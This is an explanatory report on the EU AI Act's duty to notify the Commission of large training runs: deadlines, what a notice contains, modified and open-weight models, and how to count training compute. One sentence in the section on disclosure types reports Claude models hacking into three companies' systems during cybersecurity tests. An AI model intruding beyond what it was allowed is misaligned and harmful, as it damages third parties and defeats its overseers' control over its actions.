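# Notifying governments about large AI training runs: the duties and the records behind them

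## Training runs, compute and the bodies that want notice

A training run is a long computation in which thousands of chips use a huge body of data to adjust a large AI model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Since 2023 several governments have tried to get companies to tell them about their biggest runs. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has exceeded, or will exceed, a set amount of computation. The United States ordered similar reporting in 2023 and later abandoned it. Britain has no such requirement and relies on agreements with the companies.

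A developer needs to know whom it must tell about a training run, what it must tell them, and how much else it can keep private. Keeping the rest private is awkward because the files that prove the size of a run also tend to contain the facts a competitor would most like to have.

### How a large model is made

A developer starts work long before training, by deciding roughly how large a model it wants, booking or building the chips, collecting and cleaning the data, and trying out the design on small models. In pre-training, the model then learns general patterns from all this data, usually by predicting the next piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples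 and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, the developer joins the model to other software, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful content, and releases it through its own servers or as a file that anyone can download. Developers use some models internally before releasing them.

Pre-training once took 90 to 99 per cent of total training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but its share has fallen. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the post-training share at about 20 per cent for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

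Few developers publish figures for a whole run. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) is an exception. It documents six models built by a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are used for any one token (a word or a piece of one). The team pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps, continued with 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, and then spent 13.3 days on post-training. Because pre-training would use most of the computation, the team ran small experiments beforehand to settle the main choices.

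The model's error rate spiked repeatedly during pre-training, and the run went back to an earlier saved copy 40 times, once by more than 4,000 steps. The amount of computation that went into the model therefore depends on whether the discarded steps are counted.

The start of pre-training is the important date in EU law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run and treat any further development by the same company as part of the same model. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

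### FLOP, and why the law counts them

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take more than 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would take less than twelve days. The two measures are easy to mix up. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's commentary, uses "FLOPs" for both thresholds in the American order of 2023, although the 10^26 for models was an amount and the 10^20 for computing clusters was a speed. "Compute" is a looser term and can mean the chips themselves, but in the legal thresholds for models it means the total number of operations.

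The European Commission considers training compute a practical measure because it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one threshold can account for both. A model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, will ordinarily count as a general-purpose AI model if its training compute exceeds 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it belongs to the top class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

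A larger model can take less compute to train than a smaller one. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), the K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. Its 32-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because it uses all its parameters on every token and was trained on more text. A threshold based on parameters alone would treat the first run as the larger one. Both runs were below 10^25 FLOP. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the safety report's finding that the largest runs anywhere probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

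Compute can also be estimated before there is a model to test, because a company knows how many chips it has booked and for how long. *Recital 112* of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, notes that developers allocate compute up front and so can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) adds that compute is essential to training and that others can verify the amount afterwards. For instance, a cloud company that rents out the chips may be able to check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

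### When an outsider could hear of a run

Erben and colleagues identify six moments at which a developer could notify an authority. Notifying later makes the compute estimate more accurate but leaves fewer ways to act on it.

| Moment | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notice at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning of infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Approximate size of the model; the most compute available | Very high uncertainty |
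| Design of the model | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data | Compute estimate still loose |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and settings | Method may still change |
| Commitment of chips | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and resources | Little time for the authority to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measured consumption | Developer has already committed the money |
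| End of training | Typically after 2–6 months | Exact total | Too late for prevention |

The study favours notification when chips are committed, at which point the developer has a confident estimate and has not yet spent most of the compute. Its dates are uncertain, however. Elsewhere it says that developers settle the allocation of compute three to four weeks before training and become sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before it. The study drew on limited public information and informal conversations with company employees, so a regulator would be unwise to base a schedule on any of these figures. A company that trains one model continuously also has no day 0 from which to count.

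The best argument for early notice is that testers need time. If an authority needs four weeks to assemble staff and equipment, it must receive notice at least four weeks before the model is ready. This matters most for models that developers plan to release for download, since *Recital 112* warns that compliance measures may be harder to apply after such a release. Notices from many companies would also give a government a view of the industry, including who is training models and at what scale, which it could not easily get from press releases.

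Opponents can object that notification risks leaks, since a notice reveals that a new model is coming and supporting details about the cluster and the design would be worth stealing. They can also object to the burden on companies and the authority. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold within months. Compute is also a weaker guide to ability than it was, because developers now get much of their improvement from methods that, as Epoch AI notes, legal counts often leave out.

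The worry about leaks depends heavily on how much has to travel with the number. In the EU the required minimum is slight.

### Five kinds of disclosure

A notification is a message that a model has met or will meet a threshold. The European Commission expects it to include the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company estimated it. A company that wants to argue that its model is harmless despite its size has to send much more, such as forecast test results.

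Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must keep a technical file up to date for as long as the model is in use. The provider keeps the file and hands it over if a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. Businesses that build products on the model are also entitled to documentation.

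Model access lets outsiders test the model directly, for example by asking it for help with a cyberattack and checking how it responds. No compute figure can replace such a test, and testers can run one without knowing how much compute was used to train the model.

Incident reports cover things that have gone wrong, often long after training. In late July 2026, the American company Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Sandle reported for Reuters. A notice of a training run could not have included these intrusions, whether or not they met the legal definition of a serious incident.

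Public disclosure is for everyone else, including authors who suspect a company trained on their books. The AI Act requires a published summary of the training content. The K2 Team went much further and released 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 saved copies of its models and the logs of 58 training runs.

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the documentation and public summary duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the notification and incident reporting duties apply only to providers of systemic-risk models. People probably confuse these duties partly because notifications, incident reports and safety reports all go to the AI Office through the same confidential platform, EU SEND, which the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tells providers to use.

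### Who receives what

The AI Office is a regulator that can demand documents and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month.

Most AI safety institutes test models but have no legal powers. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give it access under voluntary agreements, and the minister responsible told Reuters that it gets early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. Its American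 counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work by OpenAI and Anthropic with both bodies in 2025. According to the AI Security Institute (2026), an international network links such institutes in the EU and nine countries, including Japan, Kenya and South Korea.

The British arrangement depends on the companies' willingness to cooperate. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a regulator that could compel access (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). An agreement to test a finished model before release also does not by itself give the government notice of a training run before it starts. In its first year the AI Security Institute concentrated on systems likely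 to match or beat the best available, which means guessing what is about to appear.

Trade and security ministries have a different interest. The American order of 2023 put the Commerce Department in charge of the reporting scheme. The scheme covered large computing clusters as well as models, presumably because the government wanted to know who could train a powerful model and who was already doing so. Testing bodies and trade ministries can overlap, since CAISI, which tests models, is part of the Commerce Department.

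### The training-run record

An official who doubts a compute figure will want to see what the company wrote down at the time. A "training-run record" is the developer's internal file of what it planned and did, covering hardware, compute, data, any earlier models it used, and the decisions along the way. The term has no legal standing, and the laws require particular facts without prescribing such a file.

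The *K2-Horizon* release illustrates what a training record can contain. It lists the type of chip, the number of chips in each server, and the number of steps and tokens for every stage. The team saved a copy of the model about every 250 steps and usually kept one copy per 5,000 steps for later evaluation. It also distinguished automatic restarts after hardware faults from "interventions", its term for deliberate human changes to the settings, data or code. An investigator would probably look at the interventions first. Even this unusually open record is spread across a model library, a code archive and a separate site for logs.

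Erben and colleagues propose that companies draw on four things when they notify: the cluster's specification, how efficiently the developer expects it to run, the assumptions behind the compute estimate, and a timetable with milestones. The Commission's minimum is the estimate and the method used to produce it. The longer list would make the estimate much easier to check, but the assumptions can include the model's architecture and training recipe, which developers rarely publish.

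## The EU duty to notify the Commission within two weeks

Article 51 of the EU AI Act defines general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 52 requires their providers to notify the Commission. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, among other changes, but did not alter the notification procedure. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online text of the article that marks changes from the Omnibus, shows none.

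### When the two weeks begin

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These capabilities can't be tested before the model exists, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, even if it is below this threshold.

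Under Article 52(1), the duty to notify depends on a model's capabilities, which are presumed if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Read literally, the article would require a company to notify the Commission if it matched the best models with an unusually efficient run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. However, the European Commission says in its answers to frequently asked questions that it expects no notice below 10^25 FLOP unless it has designated the model. This spares companies a difficult judgement, but the Commission has to find the efficient models itself.

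A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks can run from the day training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations, whether or not anyone noticed, or from the day the company learned that it would. Article 52 has no express rule for choosing between these dates, but the earlier one has to govern. A company that foresees the crossing always does so before it happens, so the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would have no effect if the later date governed.

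In its guidelines, the European Commission relies on Recital 112 to conclude that providers should estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the provider should track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold. The duty to notify arises when the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, a standard well short of certainty.

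That test is hard to apply near the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, so a run planned at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could end at about 1.2 × 10^25 and still be within the accepted margin of error. The guidelines give no probability at which a crossing becomes reasonably likely. A company in this position would do well to ask the AI Office, which encourages informal contact during training.

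The guidelines also set a deadline for the estimate but no earliest date. A company that makes its estimate the day before training starts could notify the Commission almost two weeks into the run and still be on time. Erben and colleagues prefer an earlier point, when the developer commits the chips, but the notice would still come early in a run that lasts months.

A company could argue that it owes the Commission nothing before release, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market, and a "provider" is by definition someone who places a model on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that both provisions survived the amendments.

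The duty can probably arise before a model's release, though the argument that it begins only at release is reasonable. Developers have usually used most of the compute by release, so the words "will be met" would rarely apply if the duty began that late. The Commission's guidelines expect companies to notify it if they are training, or planning to train, a model they intend to place on the EU market, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

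The European Commission does not appear to have changed its reading since it published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In May 2026 the download page still showed the date 18 July 2025 and no revision. The Commission's later answers to questions repeat the main points, including the estimate before training.

### What the company sends

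Article 52 requires "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For a run that has not started, this can only be a forecast. The European Commission asks for at least the compute figure and the method behind it, including any approximations. The permitted error is 30 per cent, so the second digit of a figure such as 2.3 × 10^25 carries little information.

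A company could fit this on one page. It might state that it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed it expects to achieve and the length of the run, then added an allowance for post-training. It is unclear whether the company must also disclose the value of each input. The phrase "description of the approach" suggests only the formula, but the article's wording is broader, and an official can hardly check the total without the inputs. A company that wants to protect the details of its cluster could submit only the formula and the total at first and wait for the AI Office to ask for more.

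The European Commission requires providers to send the notice through EU SEND. According to the Commission's page about general-purpose AI obligations, the AI Office also runs a mailbox for companies that need to notify and offers them practical guidance. A company outside the EU may submit through its authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that acts on its behalf. The company doesn't have to appoint a representative until before it places the model on the market, so it may have to send the notice itself at the planning stage.

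### Two imagined providers

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, intend to sell a new model in the EU. Alder settles its plans on 11 January 2027 and expects to use 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Birch calculates on 15 February that it will need 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total, so it sends no notice and starts training on 1 March. In June its researchers find that more reinforcement learning keeps improving the model. On 29 June Birch's managers approve an extension that will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

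| Event | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before pre-training | 11 January 2027 | 15 February 2027 |
| Pre-training starts | 1 February | 1 March |
| Company learns that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | 11 January | 29 June |
| Last day for the notice | 25 January | 13 July |
| Count passes 10^25 FLOP | 17 March | 26 July |
| Release in the EU | 1 July | 3 September |

Alder's notice reaches the Commission a week before training starts and more than five months before release. Birch's arrives after pre-training has finished, just over seven weeks before release. Both companies have complied. An authority that needs a month to assemble a testing team could do so before either release, but it would have only about three weeks left to test Birch's model.

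An official could also dispute Birch's date. If the researchers asked for the extension on 14 June and everyone expected approval, the official might say the crossing was reasonably likely from that day, which would bring the deadline forward to 28 June. Birch would want a dated record of the request, the decision and each revised forecast.

Suppose nobody at Birch updates the forecast, and an engineer notices on Friday 6 August that the count passed 10^25 on 26 July. The notice is due by Monday 9 August. If the engineer had noticed a week later, the company would already have been in breach.

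The duty to notify and the other systemic-risk duties start at different times. According to the European Commission, the other duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition. For Alder that is 17 March, seven weeks after its notification deadline.

### Contesting the classification

A provider above the threshold can argue, with its notice, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, and considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, so a company with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 has some basis for this argument.

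A company that contests the classification bears the burden of proof and has to produce evidence. The Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results, for instance from a scaling analysis, which predicts a large model's scores from those of smaller ones. It also strongly advises companies to describe the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the treatment of the data and the training techniques. A company that simply notifies the Commission can keep much the same facts to itself, so a developer with valuable methods may prefer to accept the classification.

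A company cannot keep a model out of the class by pointing to safeguards such as filters or refusal training, because the Commission considers that these reduce a risk the model still presents. The company can use the same safeguards to meet its duty to mitigate risk.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the company is told of the decision, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide.

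Notifying early makes it harder for Alder to provide good evidence, because in January it has no model to test and its forecasts may be poor. The European Commission has eased this problem by saying it may consider information sent after the notice and may attach conditions for a later reassessment. Alder could notify on time, make its case using the forecasts it has, and send test results in the summer.

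If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the company must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and the request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the company must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can also designate a model because the company failed to notify it. The duties then apply retroactively from the day the model met the condition, and the company may face a fine.

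### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and a company that counts as its provider must notify the Commission.

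For an original model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Often the modifier does not know the original figure, because the developer has not published it. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. In the example this is a sixth of the true limit. A modifier therefore has good reason to look for a credible outside estimate. When a large developer keeps its figure secret, its customers can end up with duties they would not otherwise have.

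The rule also leaves a gap when the original model is below the threshold. For example, one company might train a model with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which requires no notice, and another might then add 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the second company is not a provider under the one-third test because it added only 31 per cent of the original compute. Neither company would have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still find that the change was significant or designate the model.

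It can also be unclear who modified a model. A business may fine-tune a model through the original developer's servers without holding the weights (the model's trained parameters). The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding whose modification it is. If the modification is the original developer's, it is part of the original model's lifecycle, and its compute counts toward the developer's total.

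### Runs and models from before August 2025

Article 52 has applied since 2 August 2025. Some companies had already trained a systemic-risk model by then, or were training or planning one, for release after that date. The European Commission expected them to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August 2025. The Commission could not fine anyone for another year, but it can now penalise a company that still has not complied.

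Models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadline depends on when a model was placed on the market, regardless of when it was trained. If two models finished training on the same day in June 2025, one released in July would have almost two years longer to comply than one released in September.

During the first year, the European Commission was lenient about the more complicated duties but not about notification, which it lists among the straightforward ones and expected without further delay.

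### Hard cases

A company may have to notify the European Commission about a model it never sells. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market, at least if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. The duty would therefore apply to a bank that built a huge model and used it to decide on loans. It is harder to classify a developer that keeps its largest model in-house and uses it to train a smaller one for sale. The large model looks essential to the product, but the Commission's guidelines do not address this example. A developer that used the model only to help its own staff with research would have a stronger case for not notifying.

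The Act excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The word "solely" makes this exclusion narrow for a commercial laboratory, whose prototypes are usually meant to become products. The definition of a general-purpose model separately excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and that exclusion ends when the model goes to market. If a company decides in April to sell a prototype that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP the year before, the prototype has already met the numerical condition. Article 52 contains no separate deadline for such a change of plan, so the sensible course is to notify at once, and certainly within two weeks of the decision.

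Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notice if the company abandons the run. Suppose Alder notifies in January and stops in February at 6 × 10^24 FLOP because the design has failed. The model never met the condition, so Alder would presumably write to the AI Office and explain. If Alder instead stopped at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and shelved the model, it could say that it had placed nothing on the market. But under the guidelines, a company that later starts another model from the shelved weights has to include the compute that produced them in the new model's total.

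Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not exempt from notification. The Act frees some open-source providers from keeping technical documentation and appointing a representative, but the European Commission confirms that this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. The company that uploads the model is the provider, even if another firm runs the hosting site. It must meet the ordinary two-week deadline, which may fall months before the upload.

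A developer can try to avoid the duty by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU. The European Commission then treats whoever brings the model into the EU as its provider. A small European company that built such a model into its app could therefore have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model it had no part in training, and would probably struggle to state the training compute to two significant figures.

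The Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a provider that has already notified does not have to notify again when it releases a version under a new name. Compute used for later updates still counts toward the threshold, so an update could push a model over it even after the model has been on sale for a year. A new pre-training run normally begins a new model, even if the company keeps the old name.

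Under this reading, if a version released in December 2026 descends from a model that was on the EU market before August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission accepts that this can happen and that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether it has. It chose the rule for legal certainty, having found no good boundary between a minor update and a new model. The drawback is that a company can postpone its duties by continuing to train an old base model, which matters more as post-training takes a growing share of the compute.

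### Documents that follow under the Code of Practice

For many companies, the notice also starts a timetable under the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show they meet the Act's other duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has the same duty to notify, because that duty comes from the Act.

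A signatory needs a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide account of how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, it must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before release. If Alder and Birch notified on their last permitted days, their frameworks would be due on 22 February and 10 August. Alder's would be due before its model had crossed the threshold. Under Measure 1.4, a signatory has five business days after confirming the framework to give the AI Office a copy.

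The framework must also set out who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The same measures require the company to give the people with these responsibilities adequate staff, money, information and computing resources.

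The forecasts in the framework are more interesting for early warning. A signatory defines tiers of risk, for example by how much a model could help with a cyberattack, and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These estimates can cover models that the company has not yet planned in detail, and they concern how dangerous a model would be rather than its size, which is what the notice covers. However, they are guesses, and the company making them has an interest in the answer.

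A Model Report covers an individual model, including the results of its risk assessment and the reasons for considering its release acceptable. Measure 7.7 requires the signatory to give the report to the AI Office by the time of release, which is 1 July for Alder and 3 September for Birch. The signatory may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith.

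Companies that have not signed the Code have to tell the AI Office how they will comply by other means. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code, and warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one. In late October 2026, its page on Article 52 linked to the guidelines but not to a list. Its press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), doesn't mention a list or any designated model.

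Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests, sent on 24 August 2026, included additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The AI Office evidently has some working list of its own.

The Commission has a fair reason to withhold some entries, since listing an unreleased model would announce its launch and reveal that the training run was larger than 10^25 FLOP. That reason is much weaker for a model already on sale. Article 52(6) sets no date for publication, and the delay makes it harder for companies that modify models to work out which limit applies to them. A company that does not know the original model's compute must still know whether the model is classed as systemic-risk, because the substitute limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a hundredth of that for any other. Until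 the Commission publishes the list, the company has to ask the original provider or guess.

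## How the compute of a training run is counted

A company needs a figure for its training compute before it can tell whether it must notify the European Commission. Two competent engineers can reach different figures for the same run because they count different work or measure it differently. A short annex to the Commission's guidelines covers both what to count and how to measure it.

### What belongs in the total

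The threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to cumulative training compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning as examples of what this includes. The Commission decided against a complete list because training methods change too quickly. As a general rule, it says a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission also specifies how to treat some common cases.

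| Compute spent on | Count it? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | At every stage of training |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Includes samples the company discarded |
| Training weights that the model inherits | Yes | Through merging, averaging or starting from existing weights |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Not required | Can be impossible to tell from other public data |
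| Evaluations and red-teaming | Not required | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Not required | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Not required | A parent is a model that another model learns to imitate |
| Training reward models and value functions | Not required | These helper models score or predict results during training |
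| Recomputing activations | Not required | Repeats intermediate calculations to save memory |

Synthetic data is training data that a model generates. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, since it needed them all to find the 10. It doesn't have to count this compute if the data is publicly accessible. Read literally, this exemption lets a company reduce its total by publishing the data, although its competitors could then use the data too.

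The K2 Team's run went back to an earlier saved copy 40 times, each time abandoning the training steps done since that copy. The final parameters contain nothing from those steps, so they look much like failed experiments, and a provider can probably leave them out. If it counts chip time, it has to subtract them deliberately, because the chips were running during those steps too.

The Commission uses a narrower count for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models. This count includes only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, so one model can have two correct compute figures.

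### Two ways to measure it

A provider may use any method that is accurate enough, and the Commission describes two. The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieved.

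If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. For example, 4,000 chips for 14 days followed by 8,000 chips for 21 days total 224,000 chip-days, the same as 8,000 chips for 28 days. If the provider uses several types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

Utilisation is usually the least certain input. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. Monitoring software often uses "utilisation" to mean the share of time a chip was busy. A chip can be busy almost all the time and still run at 40 per cent of its peak speed, so a company that put the wrong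 percentage into the formula could more than double its estimate.

The architecture-based method starts from the model. In its general form, a provider multiplies the number of passes through the network by the number of operations in each pass. For many dense transformers, this simplifies to:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Training a dense transformer takes about 6 · P · D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters for every token. For each token, the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about four more operations per parameter. Generating text requires no backward pass, so it takes about 2 · P · D operations,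 where D is now the number of tokens generated.

Some developers count a multiplication and the addition after it as a single operation. Epoch AI doubles such figures before recording them, and a provider that forgot to double them would report half its real compute.

D includes a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. In another, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to less, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

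The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text. The omitted computation grows with the length of the text, but leaving it out often makes little difference to the total. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues obtained 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, though only about 5 per cent of that model's training used very long texts.

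The Commission's footnote on long texts seems to contain a mistake. It limits the formula to models with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context. For a context of a million tokens, that means well over 83,000 parameters, which any language model has. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites compares the context with the model's width instead, and the Commission probably meant to do the same. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Under the paper's test, a model with a width of 10,000 would need the detailed calculation well before its training texts reached 120,000 tokens.

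### The example run

An invented case, "the example run", shows how the pieces add up. A company pre-trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) = 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The company then checks this against its machines. It used 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 28 days, which is about 2.42 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the figure the Commission uses for the H100, and utilisation was 40 per cent:

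8,000 × (2.42 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The two results differ by about 2 per cent, which is closer than a company should expect. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models with published details and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

This count alone would put the model below the threshold. But the company also used an earlier model of the same size to generate 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic data. The tokens it kept are already among the 13 trillion, but it also has to count the compute used to generate all 5 trillion, including the tokens it discarded.

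After pre-training, the company used reinforcement learning. The model generated 6 trillion tokens while attempting problems, and the company updated the parameters on 3 trillion of them.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion × 13 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
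| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | 2 × 100 billion × 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| Updating parameters on the attempts | 6 × 100 billion × 3 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.18 × 10^25 |

The total is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and post-training takes the run over the threshold. A company that had planned the post-training from the start should have included it in the estimate it made before pre-training.

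Under the Commission's narrower count for the 10^23 threshold, the same model would come to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the sum of the compute used for pre-training and for the later parameter updates.

### What the 30 per cent margin does

A provider's estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent of the reported figure, and the provider uses its best judgement to decide whether the estimate is that accurate. This margin gives wide ranges for the example run.

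| Estimate | 30 per cent lower | 30 per cent higher |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, 7.8 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| Final total, 1.18 × 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 1.53 × 10^25 |

Both ranges include the threshold, as does the range around any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, but the Commission bases the duty to notify on the estimate itself. The company can't avoid notifying by subtracting 30 per cent from 1.18 × 10^25. A company whose complete and honest estimate was 7.8 × 10^24 would not have to notify just because the top of its range is above the threshold, though it would have to keep the forecast up to date.

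The margin allows for measurement uncertainty, but a company can't use it to leave out whole stages. The final total is 51 per cent higher than the pre-training figure of 7.8 × 10^24, so a company that reported only pre-training as its cumulative compute would be far outside the margin.

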